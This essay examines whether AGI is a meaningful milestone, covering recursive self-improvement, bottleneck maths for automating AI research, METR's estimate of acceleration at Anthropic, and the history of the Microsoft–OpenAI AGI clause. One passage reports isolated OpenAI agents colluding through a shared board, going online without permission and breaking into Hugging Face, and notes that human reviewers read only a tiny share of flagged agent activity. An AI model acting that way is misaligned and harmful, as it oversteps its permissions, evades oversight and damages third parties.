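People who think human-level AI has already arrived often accuse doubters of changing the standard as machines improve. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* cites a friend of the writer, who says that most people in 1995 would have called today's systems humanlike or better. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that once a machine has an ability, people start to regard that ability as merely mechanical. Chess lost its importance as a sign of intelligence after Deep Blue, and GPT-4.5's success in the Turing test received little news coverage.

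The usual reply is that the tests turned out to be poor proxies. A person who plays chess brilliantly or passes the bar exam can normally do many other difficult things. Researchers had assumed the same of machines until Deep Blue showed otherwise, so it was reasonable to stop using chess as a test. The same goes for the Turing test, given how well ELIZA did.

But critics can give this reply after every success, so it needs a limit. One way to apply it fairly is to check whether they said beforehand what would impress them. George did in 2017, and ARC-AGI-3 comes close to meeting his conditions, because each game is new to the player, differs from the public examples and allows little practice. Anyone who accepted those conditions at the time should treat Astra's result as a real case of human-level performance, though only at small puzzle games. Marcus has also committed himself to a test,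 which runs until the end of 2027. A critic who rejects both results without naming a third test cannot claim to be correcting a proxy.

ARC Prize calls the gap between AI and human-level AGI "definitionally a moving target" and designs a new test when models catch up with the last one. Chollet has said that AGI will be here when it is no longer possible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. This standard is clear and doesn't depend on any one test being a good proxy, but it counts only the tasks on which people do better. It is also easy to create tasks that are simple for a computer and hopeless for a person, yet nobody would conclude from this that humans lack general intelligence. Under Chollet's rule, AGI arrives only when AI's last weakness relative to ordinary people disappears, so Grace's argument about uneven skills applies fully.

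## Whether anything changes when AI reaches human level

AI could lose its last weakness relative to people without anything else notable happening that day. Human level is a landmark in AI development only if something happens there that wouldn't have happened a little earlier or later. The best-known reason to expect such a change dates from 1965.

### Machines that design machines

The British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine, far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than any person could. Those machines could design still better ones, and so on. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

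"Unquestionably" is too strong. Suppose the first redesign makes the machine 10% better, the next 5%, the one after that 2.5%, and so on. The machines keep improving forever, but none is more than about 21% better than the original. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make the same objection more generally in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They argue that even if AI did all AI research, an explosion need not follow if new ideas become harder to find or if the process runs short of something else, such as computing power.

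In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compared AI progress to a train that probably won't stop, or even slow down, at Humanville Station. Human ability is just the level evolution happened to leave our species at, so there is no obvious reason for engineers' methods to stop working there. But if progress continues unchanged past human level, then reaching that level isn't a turning point. The important event in Bostrom's account is the "crossover", when a system's own work becomes the main cause of its further improvement. A system might reach the crossover well before or well after it matched people at everything.

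Good's argument also depends on only one of his machine's abilities, designing machines. Today that means AI research, which includes having ideas, writing code, running experiments and deciding what to try next. A system would have to be able to do AI research to start an intelligence explosion, but it might not need other human skills, such as cooking or comforting a patient.

AI may well acquire this ability early. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out that AI research happens mostly on computers and has many clear measures of success, and that AI companies know their own work better than anyone else's. The paper's 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, and senior staff from OpenAI and Anthropic. Chan and colleagues estimate that if an AI matched expert researchers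 and cost no more to run than current systems, one leading company's computers could support the equivalent of millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. Even if the AI cost a hundred times as much to run, the same computers could support tens of thousands, so Grace's distinction between human level at any cost and at human cost may matter less in AI research than in most jobs.

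### Why the last tasks matter most

Until AI can do all of the research, people have to do the rest, and they limit the pace. Let $f$ be the share of the work that AI takes over, measured by how long it used to take people, and let $s$ be how many times faster AI does it. The whole process then speeds up by

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{1 - f + f/s}$$

Suppose a project takes people 100 days, and AI can do half of the work 100 times as fast. The AI's half now takes half a day, but the human half still takes 50 days, so the project finishes only about twice as fast.

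| Share of the work AI does | Speed-up if AI is 10 times as fast | Speed-up if AI is 100 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 |

The computer designer Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that the part of a job that can't be divided among processors limits how much extra processors can speed it up. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to AI research, where the limit is the work that AI can't yet do. If AI is 100 times as fast as people, automating the last 1% of the work doubles the overall speed. AI that matches researchers at half or even nine-tenths of their tasks therefore speeds up research far less than AI that matches them at every task. This is the best argument for a real landmark, but it places the landmark at the complete automation of AI research, not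 at human-level AI in general.

AI Futures' *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines the automated coder milestone as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming. An automated coder would fall short of human-level AI, because people could still be choosing the experiments, and they would limit the pace of AI development.

The size of the final jump depends on how fast AI is. If it works only ten times as fast as people, automating the last 1% of the work increases overall speed by 9%.

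The formula also assumes that the human work in the remaining tasks stays fixed, but people have to check what AI produces. If AI does 90% of the work at 100 times human speed, and checking it takes people a tenth of the project's original time, the speed-up falls from 9.2 to 4.8. A company can avoid this loss by checking less. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude spends about 80% of the time in its working sessions waiting for a human. If no human had to respond, those sessions could finish in a fifth of the time. A company under pressure from rivals might therefore reach complete automation by stopping the checks before its AI was as good at research as the people it replaced.

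Some delays come from waiting for computers rather than people. Chan and colleagues note that training a leading model can take three months or more. If such waiting made up a fifth of a project's original time, and nothing shortened it, the project could never run more than five times as fast, even with no humans involved. That limit would remove most of the final jump in speed.

The most doubtful assumption is that every task must be done in a fixed amount. Researchers can often do more of one thing to make up for less of another, such as running many small experiments when they lack the judgement to pick the right one. Economists often describe this kind of substitution with a Cobb–Douglas function, for which the speed-up would be $s^f$. If AI is 100 times as fast ($s = 100$), automating half the work ($f = 0.5$) gives a speed-up of 10, 90% gives 63, and 99% gives 95, so complete automation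 adds only another 5%. On this assumption, most of the acceleration comes before full automation, and reaching full automation is not a distinct milestone.

Nobody knows which description is closer to the truth. Cunningham and colleagues trace the economics of this question to a 2017 paper by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, who worked out when automation could make economic growth accelerate. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how far AI companies can substitute researchers for computing power, but their results were inconclusive. Chan and colleagues also cite a 2026 theoretical paper by Tom Davidson and three co-authors, which found that progress could explode if people automated both software and hardware research fast enough, even if some tasks remained hard to automate.

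### "AGI is not a milestone"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the idea that human-level AI is a milestone. They published "AGI is not a milestone" in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, in May 2025, soon after some commentators had called OpenAI's o3 model a kind of AGI.

"AGI is not a milestone," by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, begins by contrasting AGI with the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project had a clear test of success, because a bomb either explodes or doesn't, and its success had immediate effects. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AGI to have neither a clear test nor immediate effects. They imagine a successor to o3 with the same basic design but much greater competence. It can find any web page it needs, and it can play superhuman chess by downloading a chess program. It would meet some definitions of AGI, but it couldn't learn from experience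 without retraining and would probably fail at many real tasks. They don't think the technology's properties or its effects on the world would change suddenly at any point between o3 and this system.

Their economic argument is about diffusion, the spread of a technology into use. Electricity, computers and the internet all took decades to spread because companies had to develop useful products, train staff and reorganise, and governments had to adapt the law. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same of AI. They think people will move to other tasks as machines take over some of their current ones. They also doubt that the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage, since knowledge of how to build models spreads quickly. At the time, they put Chinese companies at most 6 to 12 months behind American ones, a gap that matters little if AI's effects take decades.

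Narayanan and Kapoor answer fears of catastrophe by distinguishing an AI's capability, or what it can do, from its power, or what its surroundings allow it to do. For example, people decide whether an AI can spend money or run a laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can keep AI under supervision however capable it becomes, and they expect businesses to have strong reasons to do so.

They conclude that nobody can tell from a system alone whether it will transform society, so people could identify AGI only in retrospect. In their view, a company's announcement that it had built AGI would have no implications for how businesses should plan or how policymakers should react.

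That last claim goes too far. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that companies have enormous incentives to declare AGI, because doing so could raise their valuations and help them attract customers and staff. Competitors and investors can't ignore an announcement with those effects, even if the technology hasn't changed.

The argument about diffusion is much stronger, but it doesn't cover the case that Good's argument depends on. An AI company that builds a better model can use it in its own research almost immediately, because it doesn't have to win over customers and its staff are already among the world's most experienced users of AI. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of its approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. The technology spread within that company in 16 months rather than decades.

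Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that AI might improve itself without limit, which could have sudden effects even if ordinary adoption stayed slow. They want early warning of this, but point out that definitions of AGI don't capture it, because a system could be AGI and still be far from improving itself, or be close to doing so without being AGI. The more careful versions of Good's argument likewise don't treat human level in general as the relevant threshold.

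Events in 2026 weakened the argument about power. In July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another while working on security tests set up a shared message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI had not meant to give them that power. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that OpenAI had designed the agents' environment badly and could improve it. But their prediction about supervision also looks optimistic. According to Pistillo and colleagues, automated monitors at Anthropic flag about 100,000 records of agents' activity a week as possibly harmful, and people read about 50 of them.

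None of this required human-level AI, so the break-in also counts against treating human level as the point where the danger starts.

### What the two camps agree on

Late in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote a joint statement with Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who had co-written *AI 2027*, a forecast very different from Narayanan and Kapoor's. Asterisk published the statement as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Some of them had spent two days at a workshop that July looking for strong disagreements about the near future, and were surprised to find hardly any.

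They all expect AI to behave like a normal technology until "strong AGI", which they define as AI that can learn, adapt, work independently and cooperate at least as well as the best humans. It could do virtually everything people do, faster and more cheaply. Until then, they expect that when AI takes over one part of AI research, another part will hold up the rest, as in the bottleneck formula, so progress will speed up, "but not dramatically so". They also agree that if companies developed and deployed strong AGI within the next decade, the result would not be normal. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that workers would move to tasks AI couldn't yet do, but strong AGI would by definition be better than people at moving to new tasks too.

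Much of this apparently large concession to the idea of a landmark follows from the definition. A machine that does practically everything better and more cheaply than the best people would almost certainly change the economy. The disagreement is about whether such a machine can arrive suddenly. Narayanan and Kapoor think it will need long experience in the real world, so they don't expect anyone to develop it in a laboratory. That need would slow its arrival and give society time to adjust. *AI 2027* also predicts continuous progress, but with a dramatic acceleration around the time AI fully automates AI research. A footnote adds the *AI 2027* view that AI could stop being a normal technology somewhat before strong AGI, especially if it takes a long time to go from matching top humans at most jobs to matching them at nearly all.

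One of their shared predictions came true quickly. They thought AI might beat the best humans on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028, possibly including ARC-AGI-3, on which Astra scored 99.9% in September 2026 with the more generous harness. Their prediction that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029 already looks doubtful, because Understanding AI reports that OpenAI released 706 significant mathematical results at once in October 2026. Whether those results count as independent scientific discovery depends on how much help the model had and whether mathematics is a science.

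Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote that their whole view might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself. The best place to look for evidence is therefore inside the companies trying to build AI that can do so.

### What has happened inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic published measurements of how much of its own research AI was doing, on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. The share of AI research that Claude "leads", with people supervising only at a high level, rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. Yet it found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

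Two months later, an outside assessment came closer to finding one. Staff from METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with access to internal data and unreleased models. They compared the company's recent progress with its earlier progress, using a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many tests. Since October 2025, scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

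Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that AI was responsible for about 80% of the company's acceleration, a figure METR called very uncertain. METR was confident that the acceleration didn't come from increasing training compute faster than before. Researchers were mainly using AI as an assistant, and there were only some signs that AI's fully independent contributions would soon matter more.

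There are good reasons for caution about the doubling. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress may have been unusually slow in the years used for comparison. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the work. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions by saying the details might help other companies go faster. In the same statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that AI was speeding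 up the company's research but that it was hard to say exactly how much.

Employees gave a much higher figure in informal polls, saying on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR regarded this as very weak evidence, but even if it were accurate, it wouldn't contradict the estimate for the whole company. If AI speeds up half of the research process twelvefold and leaves the other half unchanged, the formula gives an overall speed-up of about 1.8. Likewise, Claude can write more than 90% of Anthropic's code, as it did by November, without making progress nine times as fast, because writing code was never 90% of the work.

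People still make most of the important decisions. Pistillo and colleagues find that companies have handed AI much more of the coding than of the decisions about research direction or whether to release a model. AI is improving at these decisions too. Cunningham and colleagues report that when Anthropic compared models with human researchers on which step to take next in a project, Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models from 2025. But Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 still fails at some debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

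This doesn't settle whether human-level AI is a real landmark, because a doubling of speed while people remain in charge is roughly what both camps predicted for the period before strong AGI. They might disagree about whether a doubling counts as dramatic. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the company's models had crossed an early-warning threshold by mid-July. If they had, the change wasn't dramatic enough for experts with access to the company's private data to be sure of it in November.

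### When progress would feed itself

A doubling of speed could be a one-off gain or the start of a self-sustaining acceleration. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, uses an idea similar to the reproduction number of a disease. The gains grow if each improvement in AI leads, through better research, to more than one further improvement of the same size, and die out if it leads to less than one.

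Cunningham and colleagues express a closely related condition in quantities that companies could measure. Progress accelerates by itself if

$$r \times c \times 6.5 > 1$$

Here $r$ is the return to research, the percentage by which algorithms eventually become more efficient when research effort rises by 1%, and $c$ is the proportional increase in research effort from one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The number 6.5 measures how much the index rises as algorithms become more efficient, and corresponds to about 4.5 points per doubling of efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues take $r$ to be about 1, so $c$ has to exceed $1/6.5$, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching models had made its research at least 15% more productive.

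They estimate the real figure at about 9%. Over a period in which Anthropic's models gained 16 points, its engineers went from little or no clear benefit from AI to saying that it made them four times as productive, and

$$4^{1/16} \approx 1.09$$

Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure was very likely too high, and they conclude that AI progress isn't yet self-sustaining. But they expect the benefit per point to be rising.

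Uncertainty about $r$ is also enough to change their conclusion. Chan and colleagues cite estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 from three areas of AI research. At 1.2 the threshold for $c$ falls to about 13%, and at 1.9 it falls to 8%, which is below the rough estimate of what companies already achieve. Chan and colleagues calculate that if $r$ stayed in that range after AI had taken over all AI research, and nothing else slowed progress, it would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. They too think AI hasn't reached the threshold but is probably getting close.

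The condition requires neither human-level AI nor complete automation. Progress could become self-sustaining while people were still doing part of the research, or fail to do so even after they had stopped. Burtsev draws the same conclusion and adds that rapid progress doesn't prove that the process is self-sustaining, because more money or computing power can also produce it. A process that has just become self-sustaining may at first look exactly like ordinary progress, so nobody would notice the change when it happened.

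The change might not occur within any single system or company. Suppose each improvement at one AI company leads, on average, to 0.7 further improvements there and 0.5 at a rival that copies it, and the same is true in reverse. Either company's gains would die out if it worked alone, but together each improvement leads to 1.2 more, so the gains would keep growing.

Like "human-level AI", the term "intelligence explosion" has no agreed definition. Chan and colleagues use it to mean years of progress in months or less, while Cunningham and colleagues reserve it for capabilities that would become infinite in a finite time. A tenfold acceleration would meet the first definition but not the second.

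### From the laboratory to everyone else

Even a self-sustaining acceleration might change little outside AI companies at first. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the economy. Tasks with answers a computer can check, such as programming and much of mathematics, could improve very fast while messier work lagged. The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis could be an early example. Understanding AI suggests that the proof could foreshadow faster progress, because it took the kind of mathematical skill that also helps improve AI models, but says that nobody knows for sure.

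Most businesses have seen little effect from AI so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, published in 2026, in which nine out of ten said that AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. In the US Census Bureau's regular business survey, the share of firms using AI to produce goods or services rose from about 4% in late 2023 to about 9% in mid-2025. That growth is fast, but the change is far smaller than the change in how Anthropic writes code.

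These figures support Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the AI that exists now. They are weaker evidence about strong AGI, since a system that could learn a job as quickly as a good employee would need far less retraining and reorganisation around it. But some delays would remain no matter how capable the system was. Chan and colleagues, who take an intelligence explosion very seriously, accept that even AI far better than people might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time.

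Slow diffusion offers less protection against harm. A new vaccine has to be manufactured, distributed and injected into each person, while a new virus spreads by itself. Chan and colleagues warn that if AI made both equally easy to design, the virus could reach people first.

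## Planning by the milestone, and what has replaced it

Preparing for such changes requires deciding in advance what to respond to. Microsoft and OpenAI tried using AGI itself as the trigger. For almost seven years, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether OpenAI had built AGI. This was the most thorough test of the milestone as a planning device in any contract.

### The AGI clause

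Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. In its announcement, quoted in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI said it needed a lot of money for computing power but didn't want to shift its focus to building a product, so it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner.

In a passage that VentureBeat quotes, OpenAI later explained how the limit to pre-AGI technology would work. The board of its nonprofit parent would determine when OpenAI had attained AGI, and AGI would then fall outside Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms. Presumably the aim was to keep an investor from controlling the most powerful technology OpenAI might ever build. But the board making the decision also ran the organisation that stood to gain from excluding AGI from those terms.

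TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*, a copy of a news brief from The Verge, reports that the companies' 2019 contract became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman. The 36-page document defines AGI in almost the same words as OpenAI's charter, so the board would have had to decide for itself what "most economically valuable work" meant.

A later agreement apparently replaced this judgement with a profit threshold. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that, under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion in total. OpenAI had capped those investors' returns in 2019, but the cap was high. In an email that GeekWire found in court documents, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, remarked that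 it was "larger than 90% of public companies".

A profit figure is easier to check than a comparison with all human workers, but it measures something else. A company could earn $100 billion from advertising in a popular app that nobody would call AGI. The reported test also concerned the ability to generate the profits, so someone would still have had to judge a forecast.

Neither company's public announcements give the $100 billion figure. In a joint statement in February 2026, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft said the contractual definition of AGI hadn't changed, but they didn't state the definition. Two months later, the Financial Times described the clause using the charter's wording, not the profit test. The contract may have contained both.

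### From a panel to a calendar

The companies changed the arrangement on 28 October 2025, as part of a deal that let OpenAI turn its business into a more conventional for-profit company. OpenAI (2025) announced that if it declared AGI, an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. In the announcement, OpenAI didn't name the panel's members or say what test they would use.

The new terms also greatly reduced the effect of declaring AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, even if they were AGI, as Fortune (2025) reported. Some other rights still depended on AGI until the companies changed those too on 27 April 2026.

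| | Terms of October 2025 | Terms of April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including AGI | Through 2032 |
| Is the licence exclusive? | Until AGI | No |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a cap |
| Microsoft's access to research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | OpenAI is ending most transfers |

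Microsoft (2025) confirmed that the payments would last until the panel verified AGI. In April, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft (2026) both announced that payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Neither mentioned the AGI clause by name. Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026), a research firm that follows the company, both inferred from the new wording that the clause no longer applied. The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026), which carries the Financial Times report, says outright that the companies scrapped it.

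The companies had already agreed on the 2032 date in October, while the AGI clause still existed. In April they removed AGI from the terms that still depended on it.

### What the removal shows

Money was part of the reason. OpenAI pays Microsoft 20% of what it earns from selling its products, according to The Irish Times, and GeekWire puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at more than $20 billion. At that level, the payments come to roughly $4 billion a year. Under the October terms, they would have stopped when a panel agreed that OpenAI had built AGI. A person familiar with Microsoft's position told the Financial Times, "We gave up exclusivity in return for certainty", and said the company no longer had to fear that OpenAI would trigger the clause.

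This suggests that Microsoft, which had excellent access to OpenAI's technology and every reason to understand the contract, preferred a date to a milestone. But the companies had other reasons to renegotiate. OpenAI wanted to sell its products through Amazon, with which it had a $50 billion arrangement, and Microsoft was considering legal action over that arrangement. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* cites a report that the Amazon plan was the immediate trigger for the talks. OpenAI also hoped to sell shares to the public, and investors would probably have disliked a contract that could change suddenly.

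These motives explain why the companies renegotiated, but they are a weaker explanation for why the companies removed the clause. The companies could have settled the dispute over Amazon and left the payments tied to AGI. Their decision not to is some evidence that the clause itself was a nuisance.

It is much weaker evidence that AGI is a mirage, because companies also avoid contracts that depend on real events with unpredictable dates. A tenant would rather have a lease that ends in 2032 than one that ends when the landlord dies, even though nobody would dispute that the death had happened. Microsoft may have disliked the clause because AGI was undefined, because its date was unpredictable, or because OpenAI had too much influence over declaring it. The panel addressed the last problem, at least in principle, but the companies removed it before it had judged any cases.

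The panel would probably have had a declaration to judge soon. In September, a little over four months after the companies changed the contract, Greg Brockman said he thought OpenAI had reached AGI. Under the October terms, OpenAI could have formally declared this, and the panel would have had to choose a definition with billions of dollars at stake.

A date avoids that argument but doesn't serve the clause's original purpose. If OpenAI builds a system in 2031 that can do every job better than people, Microsoft will have a licence to it, which the 2019 contract was supposed to prevent.

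### Six traps

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and fourteen colleagues (2025) made a broader case against the milestone at the International Conference on Machine Learning. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, they argue that AGI is a bad goal to organise a field around. They list six "traps" that make it hard to choose good goals, and claim that talk of AGI makes each one worse.

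1. The Illusion of Consensus arises when people use the same word and assume they want the same thing. Most mentions of AGI in research papers, journalism and advertising repeat claims about it without asking what the speaker means.
2. Supercharging Bad Science is the use of vague concepts in claims that nobody can then refute. In one case, researchers reported that a model could link particular objects to their wider visual setting, and called this evidence of "imagination".
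3. Presuming Value-Neutrality means treating a choice about values as a technical matter. The example is "universal intelligence", a measure that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007.
4. A Goal Lottery occurs when luck or money decides which goal people adopt. OpenAI's definition of AGI by economic value is an example, since it reduces scientific and social questions to economic ones.
5. Generality Debt builds up when developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. Most papers that depend on the idea of generality never define it, although it has at least eight meanings in machine learning, from doing many different tasks to handling unfamiliar data.
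6. Normalized Exclusion is the habit of leaving other disciplines and communities out of the choice of goals. Psychologists and neuroscientists have studied human intelligence for generations, for instance, but AI developers define intelligence on their own terms, often to suit a benchmark or a product.

The third trap is the least obvious, because Legg and Hutter's measure looks purely mathematical. It scores an agent $\pi$ by the reward it can expect in every environment $\mu$ that a computer could simulate:

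$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the agent's expected reward in environment $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces $\mu$. An environment that needs a program one bit longer counts half as much. A hospital is a very complicated environment, so skill at running one would hardly affect the score. Weighting environments by simplicity is a choice, not a mathematical requirement, and they could instead be weighted by, for example, how much people care about what happens in them.

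Blili-Hamelin and colleagues admit that most of these problems are not unique to AGI. Researchers also disagree about what "privacy" and "fairness" mean, and they would probably pursue high benchmark scores even if nobody had proposed AGI. The paper claims that AGI makes these problems worse, but it supports this with examples and doesn't compare research that pursues AGI with research that doesn't. Its case is strongest for the first trap, because Microsoft and OpenAI had lawyers, billions of dollars at stake and a written definition, and still needed a profit figure or a panel to decide what their agreement meant.

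The paper recommends that researchers state specific goals, pursue several worthwhile goals by several methods, and involve more disciplines and communities in choosing them. A possible alternative to aiming for human-level AI came up in early 2018, when Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientist, suggested to Brockman that their companies work together on "extending human intellect with AI — versus beating humans". Horvitz told colleagues that the conversation was friendly but that he hadn't sensed much interest, according to GeekWire.

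### In defence of a shared goal

Supporters of AGI as a goal can say that it attracts talented people and gives them a reason to work together. OpenAI is their best example. In 2018 Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, doubted that OpenAI was worth what it was asking for, but he noted that it was gaining credibility among AI researchers very fast and described it as an effort to concentrate machine-learning talent. Its promise to build AGI for everyone's benefit probably helped it recruit, though high salaries and famous founders must have helped too.

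Blili-Hamelin and colleagues reply that AGI has mired the field in controversy rather than bringing it together. Both claims could be true, because people can rally around a vague goal even if they would disagree on how to define it. They also point out that a fashionable goal draws people away from other work. Researchers neglected deep learning for decades while industry put its money into expert systems, and nobody can be sure that today's enthusiasm is better placed.

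If researchers do need one goal to unite them, the paper suggests "supporting and benefiting human beings". That goal is hard to object to, but it is even less specific than AGI. It wouldn't help a laboratory choose between two experiments, and a company could claim to be pursuing it regardless of what products it built.

The better defence is that the idea of AGI made some people prepare early. OpenAI and Microsoft were discussing who should control extremely capable AI in 2019, when OpenAI's best language model could barely write a coherent page. A more precise term might not have prompted that discussion, because nobody knew then which abilities would come first. People can prepare in this way if they agree that something important may be coming, but a contract that stops payments on the day it arrives also needs a definition precise enough to tell when that has happened.

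The paper is also about what researchers should aim for, which is different from what other people should watch for. A health ministry might think AGI is a foolish goal but still want a plan in case someone achieves it.

### Effects, coders and task lengths

Many forecasters who agree that AGI is too vague have chosen other milestones. One of the oldest is transformative AI. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, described it as AI that brings about a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Forecasters who use this milestone don't have to ask which humans the AI matches or whether it is equally good at everything, because a system that couldn't do some ordinary tasks, such as making coffee, would still qualify if it changed the world enough.

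But forecasters still have to decide how much change is enough. One common proposal is world economic growth of 30% a year rather than about 3%, which would shorten the economy's doubling time from 23 years to under three. A forecaster who set the threshold at 10% would be predicting a different and probably earlier event. Economic statistics also arrive late, and because technology takes time to spread, the AI responsible could be years old by the time growth reached any of these levels. Transformative AI is therefore a reasonable subject for a long-range forecast but a poor trigger for a plan, since the change would be well under way before anyone could confirm it.

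An automated coder would arrive inside an AI company before AI had most of its effects on everyone else. The AI Futures test for this milestone is whether the company would rather lose its software engineers than its AI. The test specifies which humans the AI is compared with, on which tasks and at what cost, all of which most definitions of AGI leave open.

No company is likely to run the test, so outsiders would have to rely on what a company's managers say they would choose. Their answer could also change for reasons unrelated to the AI's ability. If the price of running the AI rose tenfold, a company that had passed the milestone might go back to preferring its engineers.

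OpenAI has a similar milestone, a fully autonomous AI researcher, which it wants to develop by March 2028. The Decoder reports that Altman and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, plan to decide what the phrase means when the time comes, and have stopped looking for a definition of AGI that satisfies everyone. Unlike AGI in the Microsoft contract, this goal has a date but no definition, so it is no easier to recognise than AGI.

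METR's measure, the length of task a model can complete, looks more promising because it doesn't require a finish line. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then works out how a model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. In a simple version of the curve, the chance that a model completes a task that takes a person $t$ hours is

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + t/h}$$

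where $h$ is the length at which it succeeds half the time. If $h$ is 16 hours, the model completes four-hour tasks 80% of the time. For a 99% success rate, the tasks have to be under ten minutes long.

The measure can show steady progress without anyone having to say when AI becomes human-level. But to use it in a plan, a company has to choose a task length and a success rate, and these choices can move the planned date by years. Suppose $h$ is now four hours and doubles every six months. Today's model completes half of four-hour tasks. Later models would reach 80% on those tasks after another year, and 99% after more than three years. A publisher that can discard bad drafts might accept 50%, while a hospital would probably want 99%.

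Task length has some of the same problems as the human-level milestone. The result depends on which people METR times, because an engineer who knows a program well can fix it much faster than a newcomer. Task length also doesn't measure general ability, since a model that can work on software for a week may still be unable to plan a wedding.

### Company thresholds

AI companies' safety rules set thresholds for particular dangerous abilities, so it doesn't matter much if a model's skills are uneven. A model can reach the threshold for hacking even if it is very bad at other tasks, such as plumbing.

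OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability levels, High and Critical. In the April 2025 version, a model was Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it could find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, real-world critical systems without human help. A High model needed safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needed them during development.

OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity in September 2026, the same month Brockman said AGI had arrived. Under the company's own rules, the classification called for safeguards. Brockman's claim had no such consequence, because the one contract in which it might have mattered no longer mentioned AGI. The narrower classification was far more useful than the claim about AGI for anyone deciding what to do about Astra.

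Capability thresholds still share some of AGI's faults as a milestone. "Many" and "well-defended" need cut-offs, just as "most economically valuable work" does. OpenAI also judges its own models, much as its board once had the power to declare AGI, but its incentives have changed. OpenAI might have declared AGI too early, because that would have freed it from obligations to Microsoft, whereas a company might declare a model Critical too late, because that brings expense and delay. However, some customers may be impressed by a model rated very dangerous.

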